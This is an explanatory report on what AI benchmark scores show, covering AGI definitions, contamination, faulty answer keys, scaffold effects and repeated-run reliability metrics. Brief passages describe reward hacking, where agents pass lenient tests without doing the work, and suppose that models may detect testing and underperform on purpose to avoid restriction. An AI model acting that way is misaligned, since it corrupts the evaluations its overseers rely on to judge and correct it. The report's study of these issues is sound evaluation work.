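# AI benchmark scores, real-world reliability, and how to tell when AI agents outperform humans at most tasks

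## What it means to say that AI outperforms humans

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now score close to full marks on many of the tests that researchers built to challenge them, yet they can still produce work that an employer would reject or send back for revision. How both can be true depends on what a test measures and what the claim that AI is "better than humans" implies.

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, which takes in text, images or other data and produces a response. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. The scaffold, often called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs its loop of actions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score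 so high that it no longer separates them.

A claim that AI outperforms people is really a claim about a particular model in a particular scaffold, the software around the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems; 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill; and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reports that Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with an enhanced scaffold and 66% with the benchmark's standard one, so the enhanced scaffold added about 34 points. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends testing the whole system, tools included, but acknowledges that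 a model then seems more intelligent in a better scaffold, much as a person might with a calculator.

In this report, capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Reliability is how consistently it does a task under varied conditions, and how foreseeable and limited in harm its failures are. An agent that completes a tax return correctly on two attempts out of five is capable of the task but not reliable enough to do it unsupervised. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) bases its account of reliability on safety-critical engineering and treats reliability as independent of capability, so a more capable agent is not necessarily more reliable.

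### Four blanks

The claim that AI is better than humans at most tasks is incomplete because it leaves out which tasks, which humans, what counts as better, and how often.

Whether AI outperforms humans at "most tasks" depends on which tasks are listed and whether they are measured by number, hours or money. If one of a job's ten tasks takes up 60% of the paid hours, an agent that is better at the other nine outperforms humans at most of the tasks but only 40% of the work by hours. It also matters whether one counts tasks or whole occupations. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The change in wording moved the median by 69 years, even though machines that could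 do the first would seem technically able to do the second.

The humans in the comparison can be anyone from an average adult to the best person alive. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a "well-educated adult". An agent could be much better than either group at reading a balance sheet and still be worse at it than an average accountant. Comparing AI with the best person alive is statistically difficult, because the best performer in a sample of fifty volunteers, for example, is unlikely to be the best in the world. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile in one of their example profiles. They note that the sample's maximum would be a stronger standard, but that its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

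An agent can outperform a human on quality, speed or cost, and it can win on one and lose on another. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures usefully separate quality from speed, but they compare Astra with another model, not with a person. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to Astra, called it a fully capable AI engineer and put the cost of two days of its work at about $100, against $200 to $1,000 a day for a junior engineer doing work such as watching over training runs and fixing what broke. The saving is real only if Astra's work is good enough, and the comparison doesn't cover senior engineers.

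The last blank, how often, is the easiest to forget. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce very different results when it repeats a task, particularly a complex one with many steps. A single success shows only that the system can do the task. An average over many attempts gives a better idea of how reliably it does so, though it can still hide occasional severe failures.

### How the main definitions fill them in

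Most attempts to specify what it means for AI to outperform humans are definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed meaning. The most influential is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter specifies the kind of work, but not which humans the systems must outperform or whether a cheaper system of equal quality would count.

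Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, examined nine earlier definitions, the charter's among them, and objected that economic value may miss parts of intelligence such as artistic creativity. They replaced the single threshold with a ladder:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
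- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so its English writing is compared with that of fluent writers. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues declined to put a number on "most", but they expected a very high percentage, probably below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. They placed the charter's threshold closest to "Exceptional" (the 99th percentile) and many other definitions of AGI at "Competent" (the 50th), so "AGI" can refer to systems at either level. One weakness of the framework is that it classifies systems only as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five degrees of generality instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026)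 recounts.

Forecasters need precise definitions because someone eventually has to decide whether a forecast came true. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) defined a "superhuman coder" by comparison with an AI company's own engineers. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must on average finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. These tasks don't include choosing which experiments to run. The definition is demanding on quality, speed and cost, and it covers only one occupation. The AI Futures Project has since moved to a looser milestone, the "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition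 depends on what an employer would choose, so it covers quality, speed, cost and reliability without measuring any of them separately.

The AI Futures Project's milestone for general ability is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project specifies that such a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Its stricter definition of superintelligence requires the gap between the AI and the best human to be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in a population. If the best human stood four standard deviations above the median, the AI would have to stand twelve above it. The median professional is the hypothetical person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took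 the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained for the task. This keeps the bar from varying with the size and skill of each profession.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a different definition. The AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so later gains in human productivity do not raise the standard. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and 2050 as the year if it happens. The median year for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, was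 2047. A footnote describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The 2050 forecast does not apply to that standard, which is harder and has no limit on cost.

The institute's milestone and the AI Futures Project's are similar but differ in what work an AI can leave undone. An AI that failed the same tenth of the tasks in every occupation could pass the institute's test without fully automating any job. To meet the AI Futures Project's milestone, an AI must fully automate at least 95% of remote jobs but can leave the rest untouched. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, also considers project length. Its working definition requires expert-level automation of the vast majority of non-physical work, "including complex, months-long projects".

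### Work that needs no body

Nearly all these definitions leave out physical work because robots lag behind software. They cover work whose materials and results can pass through a computer, such as drafting a contract, debugging a program or advising a customer by video. They exclude wiring a house, and also cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, one of five tests of general intelligence that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed in 2022.

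Most occupations mix physical and non-physical tasks. A nurse, for example, lifts patients and keeps records. Morris and colleagues would count the record-keeping, because they include non-physical tasks in any occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute probably wouldn't, because it counts primarily non-physical occupations and nursing is hardly one. The AI Futures Project wouldn't either, because it counts remote jobs. OpenAI's charter says only "economically valuable work", which literally includes plumbing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

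The comparison is harder when mental work also depends on the worker's presence, standing or legal responsibility. A building inspector writes the report at a desk but has to walk the site first. An auditor's analysis is all desk work, but whoever signs it is answerable for the result. Morris and colleagues would judge what a system can do, whether or not it is deployed, so legal and social obstacles do not count against it. By that rule, an agent that analyses accounts as well as the best auditor has matched the auditor, even if no regulator lets it sign. This seems right for a licence, which is a permission rather than a skill. Trust is different because it can affect the work itself. If patients tell a machine less than they tell a doctor, the diagnosis may be worse, and then the machine has done the task less well, whatever it scored on written cases.

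### One agent, several verdicts

The choice of standard can change whether an agent counts as outperforming humans at most tasks, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten desk tasks of equal weight fairly represent all non-physical work, though no real set of ten could. A company runs one agent on each task many times. On average, the agent's work beats the median professional's on nine tasks. It beats the best professional's on four and falls short on the other six. The agent succeeds on every attempt at three tasks.

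| Definition | What it asks of the ten tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, if "humans" means the median professional | Better on most | Met: nine |
| OpenAI's charter, if "humans" means the best professional | Better on most | Not met: four |
| "Competent" in Morris and colleagues | At least the median on most | Met, if nine in ten is a high enough share |
| "Superhuman" in Morris and colleagues | Better than everyone on most | Not met: four |
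| Forecasting Research Institute's milestone | Better than the 90th percentile on at least nine | Unknown: somewhere from four to nine |
| AI Futures Project's top-expert milestone | As good as top experts on virtually all | Not met: four |

The result is "unknown" because the company compared its agent only with the median professional and the best one. On the five tasks where the agent beat the median but not the best, those comparisons don't show whether it would beat a professional at the 90th percentile. It would have to do so on all five to reach nine tasks, and the company would still need a cost figure.

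None of these definitions states a success rate, though "fully automate" implies a high one, so the table does not include the three tasks with perfect records. An agent can beat the median professional and still fail often. If the professional gets a task right 80% of the time and the agent 90%, the agent is still wrong once in ten attempts. An employer who can neither catch nor tolerate the agent's mistakes could hand over three of these tasks and would have to keep a person on the other seven, although it would be unfair to demand perfection only from the agent.

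### The claim of September 2026

At the launch of Astra on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's co-founder and president Greg Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." He presented this as his personal belief and left users to decide whether the model meets the definition, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) set the remark beside the charter's wording about most economically valuable work. Brockman himself had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler).

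The weakest version of the claim is that Astra does most desk tasks at least as well as a median professional. If Morris and colleagues classify the charter's definition correctly, Astra would have to reach roughly the 99th percentile. Near-perfect scores in mathematics, abstract puzzles and hacking are strong evidence of capability on the tasks tested, but they don't establish either claim, because most paid work is something else. A critic who says AGI cannot have arrived because Astra does not match top experts at everything is using a stricter standard, and may not disagree with Brockman about any of the facts.

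## Automatically scored benchmarks and what a high score leaves out

The near-perfect scores at Astra's launch came from automatically scored benchmarks, in which a program marks the answers. Automatic scoring is cheap and repeatable, and anyone with access to a new model can run the same tasks on it within days. Researchers build such a benchmark by choosing tasks and writing an answer key or a test program. They or others then run a model on the tasks in a scaffold and average the results. Any of these steps can make the score differ from the model's ability to do real work.

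Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A reading test full of cricket reports, for example, would partly measure knowledge of cricket. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines the construct validity of language model benchmarks. From 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced such a benchmark. About 78% of these papers defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it should, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review stops at 2024, before most of today's agent benchmarks, and its percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

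### Choosing tasks that a program can mark

A program can score a task only if someone can specify beforehand what a good answer looks like, and for much paid work nobody can. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that their goals can change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the job went well. Most benchmarks leave such tasks out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that its test tasks are much "cleaner" than real paid work and that agents did worse on the messier test tasks.

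*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds its tasks from finished projects to get closer to real work. The team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, worked with more than 250 industry experts, who submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks, along with the input files, the software, the expected result and a way to mark it. Reviewers screened the proposals, engineers turned them into tasks that run on a virtual computer, and a committee of experts checked the tasks. By June 2026 the benchmark had 1,490 tasks, 323 of them still awaiting the final check. They cover 55 fields, which the team derived from the US government's list of occupations after removing those whose core work is not digital.

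Even here, the need for automatic marking affected the choice of tasks. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because there is nothing definite to check. They would accept rebuilding an existing game in a particular program, since code can compare the maps and characters with the original. Rebuilding the game is real work and may be hard, but the agent doesn't have to decide what makes a game worth playing, which is a large part of a game designer's job.

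The same limit applies to research. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. The problems relate to current research, have answers that are easy to verify but hard to guess, and would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3. This is strong evidence that Astra can do the calculations physicists need, but in a research project someone must first find a good question and work out how to make it calculable. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are poor at switching to a related, easier problem when the original proves too hard, and they tend to propose new problems full of uninteresting detail. The team could not quantify either weakness.

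Bean and colleagues also found that 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on readily available datasets, while 17% drew at least some tasks at random from a defined range. They use AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, to illustrate the problem with readily available material. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

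### Contamination and training towards the test

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. This is a particular risk for SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 coding tasks come from public software projects. Each task asks the agent to fix a real problem reported in a project, and a program tests the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a different one, although OpenAI had published SWE-bench Verified in 2024.

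Testing a model on new questions gives a rough idea of how much memory contributes to its score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the older flaws in training, so it built another version of the benchmark with flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Either way, the 100% greatly overstates Astra's ability to exploit known flaws in general.

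A check of this kind can also support a model's score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describe a test on Slay the Spire, a nearly ten-year-old strategy video game. Because the models know a lot about the game, the researchers also had them play its sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 17% of its runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't show that Astra plays the new game better, but its wins there are unlikely to come from memory alone.

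A high score that depends partly on memory can still reflect a useful ability. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent with and without web search, and Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems without search, although many of the problems depend on formulas from research papers. Astra had evidently memorised much of the literature, which is as useful to a physicist as the same knowledge in a human colleague. Memory becomes a problem when a model remembers the answer to the test question itself. Using unpublished problems doesn't fully rule this out, because some of the contributors had used AI tools to help solve theirs.

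Scores can also overstate ability when no test questions have leaked, because companies train models on tasks that resemble the tests. Much recent training rewards a model whenever a program accepts its answer. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggested that this could make models better at work a program can score than at other work. If so, automatically scored benchmarks overstate general progress even when their questions are new.

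The main defence against leaks is keeping tasks private. Sun and colleagues released only about a tenth of their tasks and plan to replace the public ones regularly with tasks from the private pool. This makes it harder to train models on the answers, but outsiders can't inspect the private tasks for mistakes.

### Faulty keys and shortcuts

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key limit how high a model can score. MMLU, a test from 2020 that covers subjects from history to genetics, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions. Lee notes that a model can't score much above 93% on it without cheating.

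A faulty answer key lowers the best models' scores the most, since a weak model would probably have got the question wrong anyway. Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had failed several more of their physics problems. When they went back to the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every case. This kind of check finds errors only where the key and the model disagree, so it would miss any mistake that a specialist and Astra had both made.

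Test programs can be too strict or too lenient. Many coding benchmarks take their tests from open-source projects, where a developer wrote them to check one particular change. OpenAI warns that such tests can reject a correct solution that differs from the developer's. If a test program is too lenient, an agent can pass without doing the work, a problem known as reward hacking. For instance, it might write code that only returns the expected answers for the test cases. METR searches its agents' runs for signs of reward hacking, first with software and then with human reviewers. In its 2025 study, several agents found the original developer's solution online, and METR excluded those runs.

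*Agents' Last Exam* uses code to score the agent's files against an expert's, which the agent cannot see. Most of the scoring programs first apply a pass-or-fail condition and then measure quality. For instructions that control a cutting machine, the program might first check whether the tool collides with anything and, if so, give the agent zero, however accurate the rest is. A minority of tasks produce something code can't easily compare, such as a video clip, so an AI model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the result.

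Epoch AI has begun to review benchmarks for such faults. Mantell and Stewart reported in October 2026 that it had graded one benchmark as "Verified" and three as "Flawed", while four others lacked enough information for a verdict. Anyone quoting a score from one of those four has no good way to know whether the test is sound. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common faults are.

### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

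Even a test program without errors may check only part of what an employer wants. METR has measured this gap in software, where it is unusually easy to see. The maintainers of an open-source project review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project. The tests mainly check whether the code works, but maintainers also care whether other people will be able to read and maintain it.

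In a 2025 study, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large software projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and found none that they could merge without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one didn't properly do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of these four. The agent had therefore done useful work, but much less than a pass suggests. The sample was tiny, and the METR staff who judged the work were not the projects' maintainers.

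METR (2026) addressed both weaknesses. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. METR also mixed in 47 changes that human developers had written and the projects had merged years before, and it did not tell the maintainers which were which.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the project had originally accepted all of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. To account for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. This adjustment reduced the gap between the models' test pass rate and their acceptance rate from 35 percentage points to about 24. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

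Some of the rejected changes had only stylistic faults, but others failed to fix the reported problem or broke another part of the program. The faults became less serious over time. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, for example, many changes went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.

The 24-point gap is not good evidence of a fixed limit on AI, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions would remove many of the faults. When OpenAI later ran Astra on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, it told the model to follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the agents look better than they were. The gap could be much smaller for current models, but we can't tell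 from a pass rate alone.

### Running the model

The scaffold can change a score by more than a new generation of models does. The clearest case is again ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. No leading model reached 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the best score in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores in two scaffolds. Its figure for the standard scaffold is 62.7%, slightly below the 66% in Forlini's news report. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are ARC Prize's, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

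| 2026 | Model | Standard scaffold | Scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI developed for its own models. GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard scaffold ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. In the adapted scaffold, it scored at least 96.7%. This suggests that Astra could work out nearly all the games and that most of its failures in the standard scaffold came from losing track of what it had already learned.

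The score from the standard scaffold is better for comparing models, because every company's model runs under the same conditions. The score from the adapted scaffold is closer to what a customer gets from a product with the same memory features. ARC Prize now publishes both. Neither is strong evidence of how well a model does ordinary work, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and it repeated in September that it was not calling Astra AGI.

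The scaffold usually has a smaller effect than this. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.2% of the tasks when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, and 20.4% when run in Cursor, another company's tool. Sun and colleagues estimate that, among well-made systems, the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of scaffold.

Testers also have to decide how to score a model's refusals to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that make it decline some scientific questions. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI passed the refused questions to another Claude model, and the combination scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which was the second-best result. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score was 55.56% and the model came 94th. The lower figure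 would be more realistic for a chemist whose questions were often refused, but it is a poor measure of what the model knows.

A model that can tell it is being tested might work more carefully than it would for a customer, or avoid shortcuts it would otherwise take. It might also do badly on purpose if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. Even a correctly calculated score would then give a wrong picture of how the model performs on the job, and readers couldn't detect this from the score alone. Real files and software make a test harder to recognise, but probably not impossible.

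### Averaging the results

*Agents' Last Exam* shows how much an average depends on which tasks it includes. It reports a pass rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completes in full, and a score, which also gives credit for partly finished work. In the first results, from June 2026, the best agent was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, with a pass rate of 24.0%. The same agent had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands. On the easiest group of tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, it passed 38.1% and scored 64.7%, while on the hardest group it passed none and scored 11.2%.

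In September OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra without saying whether this was the score or the pass rate. It was probably the score, because OpenAI's table also gives GPT-5.6 Sol 53.6%, which is closer to that model's score of 48.4% than to its pass rate of 30.3% in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a results page from a company that helps fund the benchmark. In November the same page listed Astra with a score of 73.1% and a pass rate of 42.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first, with 77.4% and 45.9%.

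The best agent earned about three-quarters of the available credit but left more than half of the tasks unfinished. The partial-credit score is the better guide for an employer who has someone to check the work and finish it cheaply, while the pass rate is more useful to one who wants to send the result straight to a client. The pass rate has nearly doubled since June, but the set of tasks has also changed, from about 150 public ones to 122, so some of the rise may not reflect progress.

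A small difference between two models' scores is weak evidence that one is better. Gemini passed four more of the 122 tasks than Astra, a lead of 3.3 percentage points. If the tasks were a random sample from a larger pool, each model's pass rate would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is larger than that lead. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

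Tasks may also depend on one another. In *TheoPhysEval*, an agent built on GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without web search and only 21 with it. The difference came largely from a set of linked problems in which the agent made an early sign error and carried it through the rest, so access to the literature probably didn't hurt its performance. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each condition, so a single error could move the total by several points. Repeated runs would have shown how often such errors happen.

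An average can also hide large differences between fields. On *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored between roughly 55% and 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but below 25% in education. Someone choosing an agent to prepare school materials would learn very little from the overall score. The scores in OpenAI's launch table also skew high, because each is the highest the model reached at any reasoning setting.

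### Saturation

MMLU shows how a benchmark becomes saturated. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Lee writes that the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and that differences that small could be due to chance. AI companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores.

Very different models can get similar scores on a saturated benchmark. In OpenAI's launch table, six models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. On Terminal-Bench Science, whose tasks come from researchers' own work, the five of these models with reported scores range from 21.4% to 64.6%. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are less than two points apart on the first benchmark but 42 points apart on the second. Similar scores on GPQA Diamond therefore don't show that progress has stopped.

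A model that saturates a benchmark, answering nearly every question correctly, can do what those questions require, at least under the conditions of the test. But its score can no longer rise much, so researchers need harder tasks to find out what else it can do. ARC-AGI-3 remained hard enough for about six months, if one counts the result with the adapted scaffold.

### What the rankings are still good for

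One reply to these criticisms is that benchmarks are mainly used to show which models are more capable, and were never meant to give the exact share of a job that AI can do. They may rank models well even with imperfect tasks and faulty answer keys, since errors that affect all models about equally don't change the order.

A standard way to test whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure is to compare its scores with those from other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that benchmarks for the same ability should produce related scores (convergent validity), and that these scores should be less closely related to scores for other abilities (discriminant validity). Mathematics benchmarks that agree with one another are more trustworthy as measures of mathematics. If they agree just as closely with tests of legal knowledge,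 they may be measuring something more general. That would make them less useful for judging mathematical ability, though they could still help someone who wants to measure general ability.

Different tests often broadly agree on how models rank. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169 in October 2026, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157. On the physics problems, which were new and unpublished, Astra solved 49, Opus 46 and Gemini 34. A comparison of three models is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the index tracking a real difference in ability. METR says that benchmarks are useful for comparing models and that forecasters should treat them as one piece of evidence.

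Rankings are less dependable among models with similar scores, and they can change depending on what is measured. Claude Fable 5.1 beats Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, by 65.0% to 57.2%, while Astra leads on Terminal-Bench Science by 64.6% to 52.6%. METR's maintainers found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and tests that only check whether code works would miss this difference. Agreement between benchmarks is also weaker evidence if companies train for all of them in the same way.

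The reply therefore holds for claims that one model is clearly more capable than another. It doesn't support the claim that a model outperforms people, because a ranking of models doesn't include human results. Only 32% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with humans.

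## Reliability measured by repeating the same task

Testers often run each benchmark task only once. The average score then estimates what share of tasks an agent would get right, but it doesn't show whether the agent would get the same task right again. Testers have to repeat the task to measure that.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents process invoices. One is erratic and has a 90% chance of success each time it tries any invoice. The other is predictable and always succeeds on 90% of invoices but always fails on the rest, perhaps because it can't handle foreign currencies. An ordinary benchmark would give both agents an average score of 90%.

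Pass@k and pass^k distinguish the two agents. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all k attempts succeed. The erratic agent has a 0.9 chance of getting an invoice right on each attempt, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. The predictable agent's pass^8 is 0.90, because it gets the same 90% of invoices right every time. The erratic agent scores higher on pass@8, because it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, while the predictable agent's score stays at 0.90.

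These two agents are the extreme cases. If an agent's average success rate is p and its attempts at a task are independent, pass^k is between pᵏ and p. It equals pᵏ when the agent has the same chance of solving every task, and p when the agent either always or never solves each task. The range narrows as p approaches 100%. When p is 99%, pass^8 is at least 0.92.

Testers can't observe these probabilities directly. They run each task n times, count the successes, c, and estimate:

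- pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. Testers average the pass^k estimates over all the tasks.

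The predictable agent is usually easier to deploy. Once the company knows that the agent fails on foreign invoices, it can send those to a person and leave the rest to the agent. The erratic agent could fail on any invoice, so someone has to check them all. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also argues that developers can debug a fixed set of failures and put safeguards around it. But if the company can't recognise the bad cases beforehand, the predictable agent may be the worse choice, because the same suppliers get the wrong payment every month and running the agent again doesn't help.

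Pass@k comes from code generation, where a program can test many attempts and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where a company needs to handle the same request correctly every time. In the benchmark, an agent looks up and changes records for an online shop or an airline while a language model plays the customer. A program then checks whether the database ends in the one correct state and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

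GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt and on about 25% in all eight attempts. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only 2% of them. GPT-4o must therefore have been fairly reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

### Tasks solved always, sometimes or never

METR found a similar mixture in newer agents. Its GPT-5 agent had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning METR predicted a 50% success rate on tasks that take a human expert that long. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore describes most of these tasks poorly.

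METR runs each task six times, so "every time" means six out of six. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would succeed in all six runs slightly more than half the time. The agent would therefore probably fail some of the tasks in the "always" group if it ran them more times.

Agents tend to solve fewer tasks every time as the number of runs increases. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of work on a computer desktop. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. It solved about 42% in some runs but not in others.

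The newest models show the same pattern on hard programming tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks written by engineers from the freelance network Toptal, running each task five times in October 2026. The table counts a task as solved only if the agent earned full credit.

| Model | Runs with full credit | Tasks solved in all five runs | In some runs | In none |
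|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 9 | 38 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 15 | 21 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 1 | 24 | 75 |

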